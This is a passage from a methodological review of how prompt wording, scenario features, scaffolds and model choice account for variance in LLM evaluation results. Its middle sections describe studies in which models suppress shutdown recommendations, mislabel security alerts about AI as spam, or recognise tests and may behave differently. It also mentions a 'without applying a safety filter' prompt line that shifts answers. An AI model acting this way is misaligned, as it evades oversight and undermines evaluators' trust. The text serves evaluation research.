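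But invalid replies can't explain all of the sensitivity. Schwager and colleagues didn't extract answers from text, and Qwen3-8B assigned only about 0.1% of its probability to anything outside the five valid options on the Big Five. Its answers still differed by 0.63 points on average between two equivalent prompts. This doesn't fully answer Hua and colleagues, because their criticism also applies to measuring the probabilities of fixed answers. A better test would let the model answer freely.

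The evidence from free answers is mixed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* includes a second experiment in which models wrote out a view in English before choosing an option. In the Qwen models, switching on the reasoning mode reduced the standard deviation across prompts to a median of 0.56 times its former size on the social axis and 0.85 times on the economic axis. But this mode also used a different temperature and a longer word limit, and it moved the economic coordinate 0.33 points to the left. In the two smallest Gemma models, economic coordinates varied more when the model wrote an answer first than when it chose an option directly.

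On the *Brittlebench* questions, step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. The creativity task gives Hua and colleagues more support, because minor rewording made no clear difference when the models wrote freely and the scorer gave graded marks. But that result comes from one task about one object.

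Rigid scoring therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the measured sensitivity, and for more of it in weaker models that often break the required format. A direct test would score the same replies both strictly and leniently and treat the scoring rule as another factor. The comparison of written and multiple-choice answers in *Navigating the digital spectrum* can't settle this, because only 12 configurations per model match exactly and the replies themselves differ.

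### Wanted and unwanted variation

Some prompt sensitivity is desirable, because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would be robust but useless. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) therefore separates changes in what the user wants to know from changes in how the user phrases the question.

One of their tasks asks how long a delivery route in San Francisco will take. Changing the number of stops changes the purpose of the question, so the answer should change too. To vary only the phrasing, they translated each question through two randomly chosen languages and back into English. They then divided the variance of the answers into three shares that add up to 1:

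- *purpose sensitivity* (PS), the variance between the average answers for different purposes;
- *articulation sensitivity* (AS), the variance between phrasings of the same purpose;
- *model uncertainty* (MU), the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt.

Purpose sensitivity is a first-order index with sampling noise in the total. Articulation sensitivity includes both the average effect of phrasing and its interaction with purpose, because the phrasings are nested within purposes. To compare wanted with unwanted variation, Kunievsky and Evans define the *meaningful variability share*:

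$$\mathrm{MVS} = \frac{PS}{PS + AS}$$

Suppose a model's estimates average two hours for five stops and four hours for ten. Each phrasing shifts the estimate up or down by half an hour, and repeated answers have a standard deviation of half an hour. The variance is then 1 from the number of stops (purpose), 0.25 from phrasing and 0.25 from repeated answers, or 67%, 17% and 17% of the total. The meaningful variability share leaves out the variance from repeated answers, so it is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%.

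This number also depends on the levels that the tester picks. If the question were about 5 or 15 stops and the estimates were two and six hours, the meaningful variability share would rise to 94%, even though the model would be just as sensitive to phrasing. Testers can use the measure to compare models on the same questions, but no natural threshold marks a model as good.

Kunievsky and Evans tested five models on everyday tasks in health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. The prompt's purpose generally explained a larger share of the variance in responses for larger models, but the difference was often modest, and the share for a 70-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently higher than for smaller ones in every area. The larger models were also slightly more sensitive to phrasing.

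They suggest that the meaningful variability share approximates the result at temperature zero, where only purpose and phrasing can change the answer. This won't hold in general, because lowering the temperature can increase the effect of phrasing, as it did for the Qwen models on the Political Compass Test.

Schwager and colleagues make the same comparison with their artefact share, which is unwanted variation divided by the sum of wanted and unwanted variation, leaving out all interactions. In the creativity study, by contrast, most of the 36% of variation that prompts explain is wanted, because a prompt that asks for surprising ideas should produce more original ones than a prompt that doesn't.

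Sometimes a factor changes both the wording of a prompt and its meaning. One of the introductory texts in *Navigating the digital spectrum* told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers, this text was associated with a shift of 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. It also made the models more willing to agree with a claim of racial superiority. The study included the text to test sensitivity to wording, but it asks the model to behave differently, so some of the resulting variation comes from the meaning of the request.

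Whether variation is wanted also depends on the task. A political persona is supposed to change answers to a political questionnaire. But when the same researchers had models with these personas judge whether debate topics express a positive or negative view of their subject, the political personas lowered average accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. A tester who needs correct labels doesn't want that variation, even though the models were following their instructions.

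Answers can also vary with the factors that should affect them and still be wrong. Kunievsky and Evans deliberately measure consistency instead of accuracy, so a model that gives the same outdated economic figures under every phrasing can score well. Similarly, a large persona effect on a questionnaire shows that a model responds to the persona, but not that it answers as such a person would. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging each persona's answers over all 625 combinations of wording and format and comparing the averages with real people's answers, but they haven't yet made that comparison.

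## Which features of a scenario drive unsafe or unsanctioned behaviour?

Tests for unsafe behaviour often place a model in a situation instead of asking it a question. The model might manage a company's inbox or review security alerts, and the tester checks what it does. Besides the wording, many features of the situation could affect the result, such as whether the model has a goal, whether people review its work, or whether someone plans to replace it.

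Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 features of the scenario. David Gringras varied the software around the model in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The two studies report different quantities, and neither reports a Sobol index.

### Twelve factors in 11 environments

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same story. In one, the model can suppress a message that recommends shutting it down. In another, the model filters email and can file a security alert about an AI system as spam. They call such actions *unsanctioned behaviour*, which they define as actions the model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. GPT-5 judged whether each transcript contained the behaviour.

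| Factor | What varies | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario want something different | 2 |
| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none | 3 |
| Oversight | Whether people will review the model's actions | 2 |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would work | 2 |
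| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | 8 |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | How firmly the prompt discourages unwanted actions | 5 |
| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | 2 |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Reasoning tag | The label that marks the model's reasoning | 8 |

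The top six factors are *strategic*. Järviniemi and colleagues chose them with *instrumental convergence* in mind, the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to protect itself and gain resources. An agent that reasons this way should respond to threats, conflicts with its goal and the chance of getting caught. The other six factors don't change these incentives.

The strategic factors have 384 possible combinations and the others have 19,200, so a full factorial design over all 12 factors would need 384 × 19,200 = 7,372,800 configurations for each model and environment. Four of the 11 environments vary all 12 factors. The environment with the fewest varies nine and would still need 921,600 configurations per model.

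Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples, or about 2,500 for each pairing of a model with an environment. That covers about 0.03% of the full design, but it is enough to estimate main effects because every sample provides information about every factor. For example, oversight was present in a quarter of the samples, so within each pairing the tester can compare about 620 samples that had oversight with about 1,860 that didn't. The other factors were drawn independently, so they have the same mix in both groups apart from chance. With the study's overall rate of 21%, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, and adding more factors would barely change it.

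Random sampling is much less informative about specific combinations of factor levels. Some levels appear in only 5% of samples, so two such levels from different factors would appear together about six times in 2,500 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues deliberately sampled some conditions more often because they expected more unsanctioned behaviour in them. For example, 89% of samples gave the model a goal and 75% included a goal conflict. This imbalance would affect a Sobol index. If a two-level factor changes the rate by $\delta$ and one level has weight $w$, its first-order variance is $w(1-w)\delta^2$. With $w$ = 0.89, this is 39% of the variance that the same effect would produce with equal weights. The study instead reports odds ratios, which measure the size of an effect without weighting it by how often each level was sampled.

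### Which factors had the largest effects

The main analysis is a logistic regression, in which each factor's level adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(x_1) + \dots + c_{12}(x_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the behaviour, and the baseline $b$ can differ for each model and environment. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because they consider a rise from 1% to 5% much more significant than one from 50% to 54%. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 33% to 50%. The variance of the rate is nearly 300 times larger in the second case, so a factor that matters mainly where the behaviour is rare can have a large odds ratio but a tiny Sobol index.

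Four factors had the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour: giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict with that goal, discouraging unwanted actions, and telling the model whether to act alone or consult people. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that the goal and the conflict each change the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased the rate 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects.

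Whether the action would work made little difference to the models' behaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that models act for the sake of consequences, since an agent trying to block a message should care whether the recipient will hear the news anyway. But the models may not have detected the clue about efficacy, which might be a meeting in the user's calendar, while goal conflicts often ran to several paragraphs. This difference matters because the size of an effect depends on how prominently the tester presents each level.

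An average can also hide real effects. Extra filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's hardly changed.

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this result comes from one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a decision to buy particular chips. Failing to send the email counts as unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for confirmation first when there was one. That might be sensible caution, even though the decision was urgent and the user was busy.

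Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four environments in which a well-meaning model was most likely to do the "wrong" thing. Besides the chip purchase, they removed:

- a scenario in which the model can report its company's espionage to someone who claims to work for the US Department of Justice;
- the spam filter, where the model might honestly take a melodramatic security alert for spam or a system test;
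- a review of test transcripts for cheating, where many models simply hadn't read all the transcripts.

Most effects stayed about the same, but in the more capable half of the models, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly, and strategic factors explained less of the behaviour. The finding that capable models are especially sensitive to conflict therefore depends heavily on how one classifies a request for confirmation.

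### How much of the behaviour is strategic?

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how well each predicts a model's behaviour. They used the *log-likelihood*, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a regression gives to the observed outcomes. A higher total means better predictions. If the regression gives a 20% chance of unsanctioned behaviour in a sample, that sample adds ln 0.2 = −1.61 to the total when the behaviour occurs and ln 0.8 = −0.22 when it doesn't.

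They fitted four regressions for each model: one with the strategic factors (log-likelihood $A$), one with the non-strategic factors ($B$), one with all 12 ($C$) and one with only the baselines ($D$). Subtracting $D$ from the others gives the improvements $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$. The strategic share is

$$\frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{A'}{C'} + \frac{C' - B'}{C'}\right]$$

On the right-hand side, $A'$ is the gain from adding the strategic factors to an empty regression, and $C' - B'$ is the gain from adding them after the non-strategic factors. The share is the average of these two gains, divided by the total.

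Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by 60, the non-strategic factors alone by 70, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors account for 60% of the total gain if added first and 30% if added last, so their average share is 45%, and the non-strategic factors' is 55%. This average over both orders is the Shapley value for two groups, and it makes the shares add up to 100%.

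This divides log-likelihood, not variance, but the two are related. When a factor changes a rate only slightly, the average gain in log-likelihood per sample is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average rate. Within one environment the denominator is about the same for every factor, so the strategic share is close to a share of variance. Between environments it can be very different. A factor that moves the rate between 1% and 2% improves the log-likelihood about 17 times as much per sample as one that moves it between 49% and 50%, although both produce the same variance. Pooling the environments therefore gives extra weight to changes in rare behaviours.

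The denominator $C'$ also includes only the variation that the 12-factor regression explains. To estimate how much it missed, Järviniemi and colleagues ran some configurations 30 times each in a few selected model-environment pairs. A larger regression, which added features specific to each environment, captured roughly half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor regression often captured much less. A strategic share of 50% could therefore cover only half of a fairly small part of the variation in behaviour.

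The strategic share averaged slightly over half across 17 models, with most models between 30% and 70%. There was too little evidence to estimate it for the other six models, often because they almost never misbehaved. GPT-5, for instance, showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of the 11 environments. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend with capability.

The exact split between the strategic and non-strategic groups isn't very meaningful. UK AISI points out that different factors might have given a different split. A study with two more strong instructions in the non-strategic group would probably report a lower strategic share for the same models. The non-strategic group also has 28 free coefficients to the strategic group's 13, which gives it more chances to fit noise. Järviniemi and colleagues think correcting for this would raise the strategic share slightly. The results do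 support the weaker claim that incentives and plain instructions both have substantial effects in these environments.

### Tuning a scenario until the behaviour appears

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite them, some about a dozen times, to get behaviour they could study. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, in which a tester tunes a scenario until the behaviour appears and then uses the same scenario to find out what causes it.

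Suppose that threatening a model has no general effect. Each version of a scenario has one rate of unsafe behaviour with the threat and another without it, and across versions both rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A tester tries 20 versions, all with the threat, and keeps the one with the highest rate. If the rates are normally distributed, that version's rate will be about 8.7% on average.

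The tester then removes the threat. If the rates with and without the threat are unrelated, the new rate will average 5%, so the threat appears to add 3.7 points, which looks like self-preservation. More calls won't expose the mistake, because the tester picked this version for its high rate with the threat, and that rate really is higher than the rate without it. In practice, the two rates are probably related, which would reduce the bias but not remove it.

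Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each revision on randomly drawn configurations instead of only the one most likely to produce unsafe or unsanctioned behaviour. A revision therefore had to raise the average rate of that behaviour over many combinations of factors. They also drew the models at random to avoid tuning the scenarios to a single model, and they preregistered their main questions and analysis.

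Some bias may remain because the random draws were uneven. Revisions that worked well with a goal conflict had more influence than revisions that worked well without one, because 75% of the draws included a conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the rates for uncommon levels too low. The four largest effects are all in the direction this bias would produce, because goals and conflicts were common, while the strongest instructions to avoid misalignment or consult people were uncommon. But the bias is unlikely to explain these effects entirely, because efficacy had only a small effect even though its draws were just as uneven, with the action working in 85% of samples.

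These safeguards make the comparison between factors fairer, but they don't make the environments typical of real use, because the researchers still selected ones in which models misbehave. A stronger check would apply the same factors to new, untuned scenarios, although many of those would probably produce no cases to analyse.

### A small share of variance and a large drop in safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is about *scaffolds*, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, splitting up its task or checking its answers. Gringras gave 2,617 benchmark questions to six models from different developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in four setups:

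- a direct call to the model;
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools;
- a multi-agent setup, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them.

The questions came from four benchmarks, which measure social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe.

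The pooled safety rate was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent setup and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points compared with direct calls, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The choice of setup explains only 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

Both results are correct. Suppose that three of four equally common setups have the same safety rate and the fourth is 7.3 points lower. The variance between setups is

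$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} \times 0.073^2 \approx 0.001$$

A yes-or-no score that averages about 0.74 has a variance of 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19, and 0.001 is about 0.5% of that.

The percentage is small because squaring 0.073 gives only 0.005, only a quarter of the answers come from the unusual setup, and the denominator contains all the variation between individual answers, most of which comes from other sources. The table shows how the share grows with the size of the drop if the other three setups have a safety rate of 75%.

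| Drop in one of four setups | Variance between setups | Share of the variance of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0001 | 0.04% |
| 7.3 points | 0.0010 | 0.5% |
| 20 points | 0.0075 | 3.6% |
| 40 points | 0.0300 | 13% |

To match the 15.1% for benchmarks, one setup would have to lower the safety rate by about 43 points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports these shares as eta-squared values for individual answers. About 78% of the variance is between answers from the same model, setup and benchmark. Gringras set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5.2, which doesn't allow it, so much of this variance probably comes from differences between questions rather than sampling noise. If we exclude this variance, the first-order index is approximately 0.02 for the setup and two-thirds for the benchmark. These values are approximate because one model has no sycophancy data,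 and the shares don't add up exactly in an unbalanced design.

Models gave a non-sycophantic answer 34.5% of the time, while the safety rate on the other three benchmarks combined was about 81%. This gap is large enough to account for nearly all of the benchmark share of 15.1%. But it is weak evidence about what makes a model unsafe, because each benchmark defines "safe" differently. A study that replaced the sycophancy questions with easier ones would report a smaller benchmark share and might find the same loss from map-reduce.

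Someone deciding whether to deploy map-reduce needs the average change of 7.3 points, or preferably the figure for their own model, since the changes range from +0.9 to −15.5 points. The share of variance is more useful for predicting individual answers. Knowing that a question came from the sycophancy benchmark helps a lot in guessing whether the answer was safe, but knowing the setup hardly helps.

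### Did map-reduce make the models less safe?

Part of the loss comes from how map-reduce changes the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the calls that answer the parts usually don't include the options. Gringras logged the calls for 150 questions. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the inputs at each step where the model answered a part.

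Gringras then reran 200 bias and misconception questions with the answer options added to every part of the split question. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4 Maverick. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause of the loss, because accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting the question.

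In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Which model was least sycophantic depended on the question format. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1% (higher is less sycophantic), but Opus led on open-ended questions, 75.0% to 60.0%. Even so, a 19.6-point gap between two equally common formats explains only about 4% of the variance of a single answer.

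These gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because a script scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could therefore produce part of the gap. Gringras found that detecting refusals with keywords instead of a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras also calculated a G coefficient to test whether a single combined score reliably ranks models by safety across setups and benchmarks. The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is wide partly because the calculation used only five models. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 when all six models are included. These results give no good reason to rely on a combined safety score, but they don't show that such a score is unreliable.

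### What makes a model suspect a test?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Testers can't set this suspicion directly, as they can set the date or the threat, so it isn't a factor in the design. But they can treat it as an outcome and use the same methods to estimate which features of a scenario change it.

Järviniemi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search transcripts for signs that a model believed or suspected it was in a test or an artificial scenario. Among the models with readable reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models showed these signs most often. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced some suspicion in 30% of the transcripts, with rates from 2% to 69% depending on the environment. In most of these cases it considered the possibility without being convinced.

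Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds that the Claude 4.5 models suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues had expected a larger effect, since the scenarios typically described these features explicitly and at length. Oversight and efficacy, which had little effect on unsanctioned behaviour, affected suspicion about as much as conflicts and threats did. A tester therefore can't assume that the features that drive unsanctioned behaviour are also the ones that make models suspect a test. The data couldn't show whether suspicion itself changed the models' behaviour.

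Where information appears can also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared hints in a user's message with hints in a tool's output. Across 15 models, the reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 2.7% of transcripts with a user hint and 0.9% of those with a tool hint. The first rate is three times the second, but if the two hint locations are weighted equally, the difference explains only about 0.5% of the variance, the same share that setups explained in the scaffolding study.

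Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used both probes and written reasoning to study open models in scenarios where an AI agent might act against its company. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. It disappeared when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on its own thinking from the model's prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues used a related instruction in 30% of their samples, telling the model to analyse its situation and how this affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

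However, a probe meant to detect whether a prompt is a test can detect its format instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. Format and purpose were correlated in the training data, so the probe couldn't separate their effects. The error fell to 7.2% when the training data contained both tests and ordinary requests in both formats.

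Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted. The 12 models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time.

They also ran a crossed experiment using only transcripts of real coding sessions. Six models had generated the transcripts, and the same six judged them, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing. An ANOVA divided the variance in how test-like the transcripts seemed:

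| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 27.08% |
| Model that generated the transcript | 11.25% |
| Judge × generator | 3.21% |
| Residual | 58.47% |

The judge's share means some models are readier than others to call almost anything a test. The generator's share is more of a problem because every transcript came from real use, so ideally it shouldn't matter which model wrote the replies. But every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. A benchmark that takes its real conversations mostly from one developer's models could therefore make its tests look easier or harder to detect than they are. Excluding the residual, the generator's first-order index is about 0.27.

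That index could reflect the users as well as the models, because people may bring different tasks to different coding assistants. To check this, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. The generator explained 2.8% of the variance with the original replies but only 1.0% when each judge wrote its own reply to the same messages, so most of the effect came from the style of the replies. The order also changed, and the tasks from Claude Opus 4.5's users now looked the *most* test-like.

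For some models, the question the judge is asked matters at least as much. On the same transcripts of software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the likely motive for the request, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live system. Li and colleagues therefore select, for each judge, the set of questions that best separates tests from real use.

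## How much of the variation comes from interactions between factors?

The regression that Järviniemi and colleagues fitted to unsanctioned behaviour has no interaction terms, so its estimated effect of a threat on the log-odds is the same whether or not the model has a goal to protect. In one exploratory check, they tested whether the efficacy of an action mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was watching, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and did not investigate interactions further. Their reasons were that interactions are harder to estimate, that many would cancel out across models and environments, and that they are probably smaller than main effects.

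Other results suggest a larger role for interactions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, splitting up the questions (map-reduce) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 percentage points but raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 points, so the effect on the same questions differed by 35.6 points between the two models. The personality study by Schwager and colleagues ran every configuration without sampling noise, so any variation that the five factors don't explain separately must come from interactions.

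The null result of Järviniemi and colleagues is weak evidence, because the check covered only three of the 66 possible pairs of factors and had little power to detect an interaction within a single model and environment. Only 15% of samples had an action that wouldn't work and only 25% had oversight, so both appear together in about 94 of the 2,500 samples for a typical model and environment. The estimate of how much oversight changes the effect of efficacy therefore has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with about two points for the average effect of efficacy. Pooling all the models and environments would reduce the error to well below one point, but it would only detect interactions that mostly go in the same direction.

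Even Järviniemi and colleagues' larger regression, which also had no interaction terms, left about half of the predictable variation unexplained in the few cases they checked. Interactions may not account for all of it. In one environment, for instance, they suspect that a random choice of transcripts, which the regression didn't include, had a large effect.

Some research on prompts uses the word "interaction" differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effect of particular words occurring together in one input, such as "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", and measures this effect by masking words. These effects aren't shares of variance across configurations, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from interactions between factors.

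### Combinations of prompt components

The cleanest measurement covers a single arithmetic question, "3+2=". *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) places up to 11 components before the question. One is an instruction with eight options: no text, a meaningless underscore, three instructions meant to help and three that contradict them. The other ten are worked examples, five correct (such as "1+1=2") and five wrong (such as "2+2=3"), each present or absent. The paper tests Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B on all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts.

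Each prompt's score was the probability that the model's first token was "5", divided by that probability for the bare question. These scores are exact, so the full factorial design has no sampling noise. The R² of a regression on only the individual components therefore equals the sum of the first-order indices, and the remaining variance comes from interactions. The regression explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, so interactions account for 28% and 24%.

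The totals are similar, but the two models responded to different parts of the prompt. The first-order indices follow from the published coefficients:

| | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ten worked examples, added up | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| All interactions | 0.28 | 0.24 |

When Lauziere and colleagues added interactions among up to four examples to their regressions, the share of variance explained rose to 85–86% for Mistral-7B but only to 78–80% for GPT-OSS-20B. The regressions did not include interactions between the instruction and the examples, so for GPT-OSS-20B at least 20% of the variance must come from those or from interactions among five or more examples.

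The instruction is the more likely source. With no instruction, GPT-OSS-20B gave "5" an average probability of about 0.7. With "Pretend you're a math expert", the average fell to about 0.04. The wrong example "1+3=2" lowered the probability by about 0.16 on average across all prompts, but it can't lower an average of 0.04 by that much, so the example must have a smaller effect when that instruction is present.

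Wrong examples also interacted with each other. In the regressions that kept only clearly significant terms, 18 of the 19 pairs for Mistral-7B and 20 of the 21 for GPT-OSS-20B included at least one wrong example. When both were wrong, the interaction was usually positive, so together they did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This may again be partly because the probability had less room to fall.

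One sum is a narrow basis for general claims, and scoring the first token prevents GPT-OSS-20B from reasoning before it answers, as it normally would. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) report broader measurements in *Model Hypnosis*. Their prompts begin with irrelevant material, such as a list of ten animals or a 20-sentence story, and end with a question that has two possible answers. Each animal, or the wording of each sentence, is a separate factor. Ten paraphrases for each of 20 sentences give 10²⁰ configurations, so they sampled 12,000 at random and fitted a regression with single-factor terms to the log-odds of the answer.

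They did this for 16 models and 12 combinations of material and question. On prompts that weren't used to fit it, the regression explained a median of about 75% of the variance. The middle 90% of cases ranged from 54% to 93%, and the full range was about 30% to 99%. The unexplained variance is an upper estimate of the interactions' share, because it also includes errors in the coefficients. Those errors are probably largest for the animal lists, where the regression has about 2,000 coefficients, or one for every six prompts.

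These results partly support the expectation that interactions are smaller than main effects. Eleven factors have 2,036 possible interactions. In Mistral-7B, these together explain 28% of the variance, or about 0.01% each on average, while the average factor on its own explains 6.5%. A tester who checks only a few pairs will therefore often find nothing, even if all the interactions together account for a quarter of the variance.

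### Rates and log-odds give different answers

Boix-Adsera and Tessler decomposed log-odds, whereas Lauziere and colleagues decomposed a multiple of the probability. The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Take two factors, A and B, each coded −1 or +1, and suppose that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + 1.5A + 1.5B$$

On this scale the effects simply add, and each factor explains half of the variance. Converting to rates gives:

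| A | B | Log-odds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | −5 | 0.007 |
| − | + | −2 | 0.119 |
| + | − | −2 | 0.119 |
| + | + | +1 | 0.731 |

Switching A from − to + always adds 3 to the log-odds. But it raises the rate by 0.11 when B is − and by 0.61 when B is +. The functional ANOVA of the rate is

$$p = 0.244 + 0.181A + 0.181B + 0.125AB$$

Each factor explains 40% of the variance in the rate and their interaction explains 19%.

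The interaction comes entirely from the curve that turns log-odds into rates, so its size depends on where the configurations fall on that curve. Replacing the −2 with 0 removes the interaction, because the curve is symmetric around a rate of 50%. Replacing it with −4, which makes the behaviour rarer, raises the interaction's share to 28%. Two studies of the same factors could therefore report different interactions just because one used a scenario in which the model misbehaves more often.

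An interaction can also appear in log-odds when there is none in the raw rates. Rates of 0.01, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.21 are exactly additive, since each factor adds 0.10. When the same rates are converted to log-odds, the interaction explains 12% of the variance, because going from 1% to 11% is a much larger step in log-odds than going from 11% to 21%.

Each factor in this example has a very strong effect, multiplying the odds by about 20. If two factors each multiplied the odds by 1.5, the curve alone could make their interaction account for at most about 2% of the variance in the rate. UK AISI reported effects of roughly that size for goals and goal conflicts, so the curve would create little interaction between those two factors at their average strength.

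No change of scale can remove an interaction in which a factor's effect changes direction. In the invented sycophancy test with the agreeing option first, claiming expertise lowers the rate when the user asks a question and raises it when the user speaks with conviction. Log-odds always rise when the rate rises, so the effect also reverses in log-odds. Interactions explain 39% of the variance in that test's rates and 42% of the variance in its log-odds.

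Which scale to use depends on the question. A company estimating how many unsafe replies a configuration will produce needs rates, and so does a tester calculating an error bar for a rate. For them the 19% from the interaction matters, because a forecast that adds the two average effects would predict a rate of 0.61 when both factors are +, and the true rate is 0.73.

Log-odds are better for testing whether a factor has a similar proportional effect in scenarios where the behaviour is common and scenarios where it is rare. They suit the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, whose environments had overall rates from 5% to 51%. But finding no interaction in log-odds doesn't mean that the factors' effects on the rate are additive, and it isn't evidence that the model processes the two factors separately. A study can report results on both scales by fitting the regression in log-odds and then decomposing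 the rates it predicts.

### Interactions with the model

The 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama 4 comes from a feature of the setup interacting with the model, rather than from two parts of a prompt reinforcing each other. Averaging over models hides this kind of interaction. Across the five models with sycophancy data, map-reduce changed the score by an average of only +0.4 points.

The formulas for two-level factors show how much the average can hide. Take just these two models and two setups, a direct call and map-reduce, all equally weighted. The average change is (18.8 − 16.8) / 2 = 1 point, so the first-order variance is 0.01² / 4 = 0.000025. The total-effect variance uses the average of the squared changes, which gives

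$$\frac{0.188^2 + 0.168^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 0.0079$$

This is more than 300 times as large. A report giving only the first-order index would suggest that the choice of setup hardly matters, although it matters a great deal for each model.

The full decomposition in *Safety Under Scaffolding* has the same pattern in a milder form. The right-hand column leaves out the variation among answers from the same model, setup and benchmark:

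| Source | Share of variance between answers | Share without the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | 69% |
| Model | 1.5% | 7% |
| Setup | 0.5% | 2% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% | 9% |
| Setup × benchmark | 1.5% | 7% |
| Model × setup | 0.5% | 2% |
| Model × setup × benchmark | about 0.8% | 4% |

The rows that involve the setup add up to a total index of about 0.15, compared with a first-order index of 0.02. These values are approximate because the design is slightly unbalanced.

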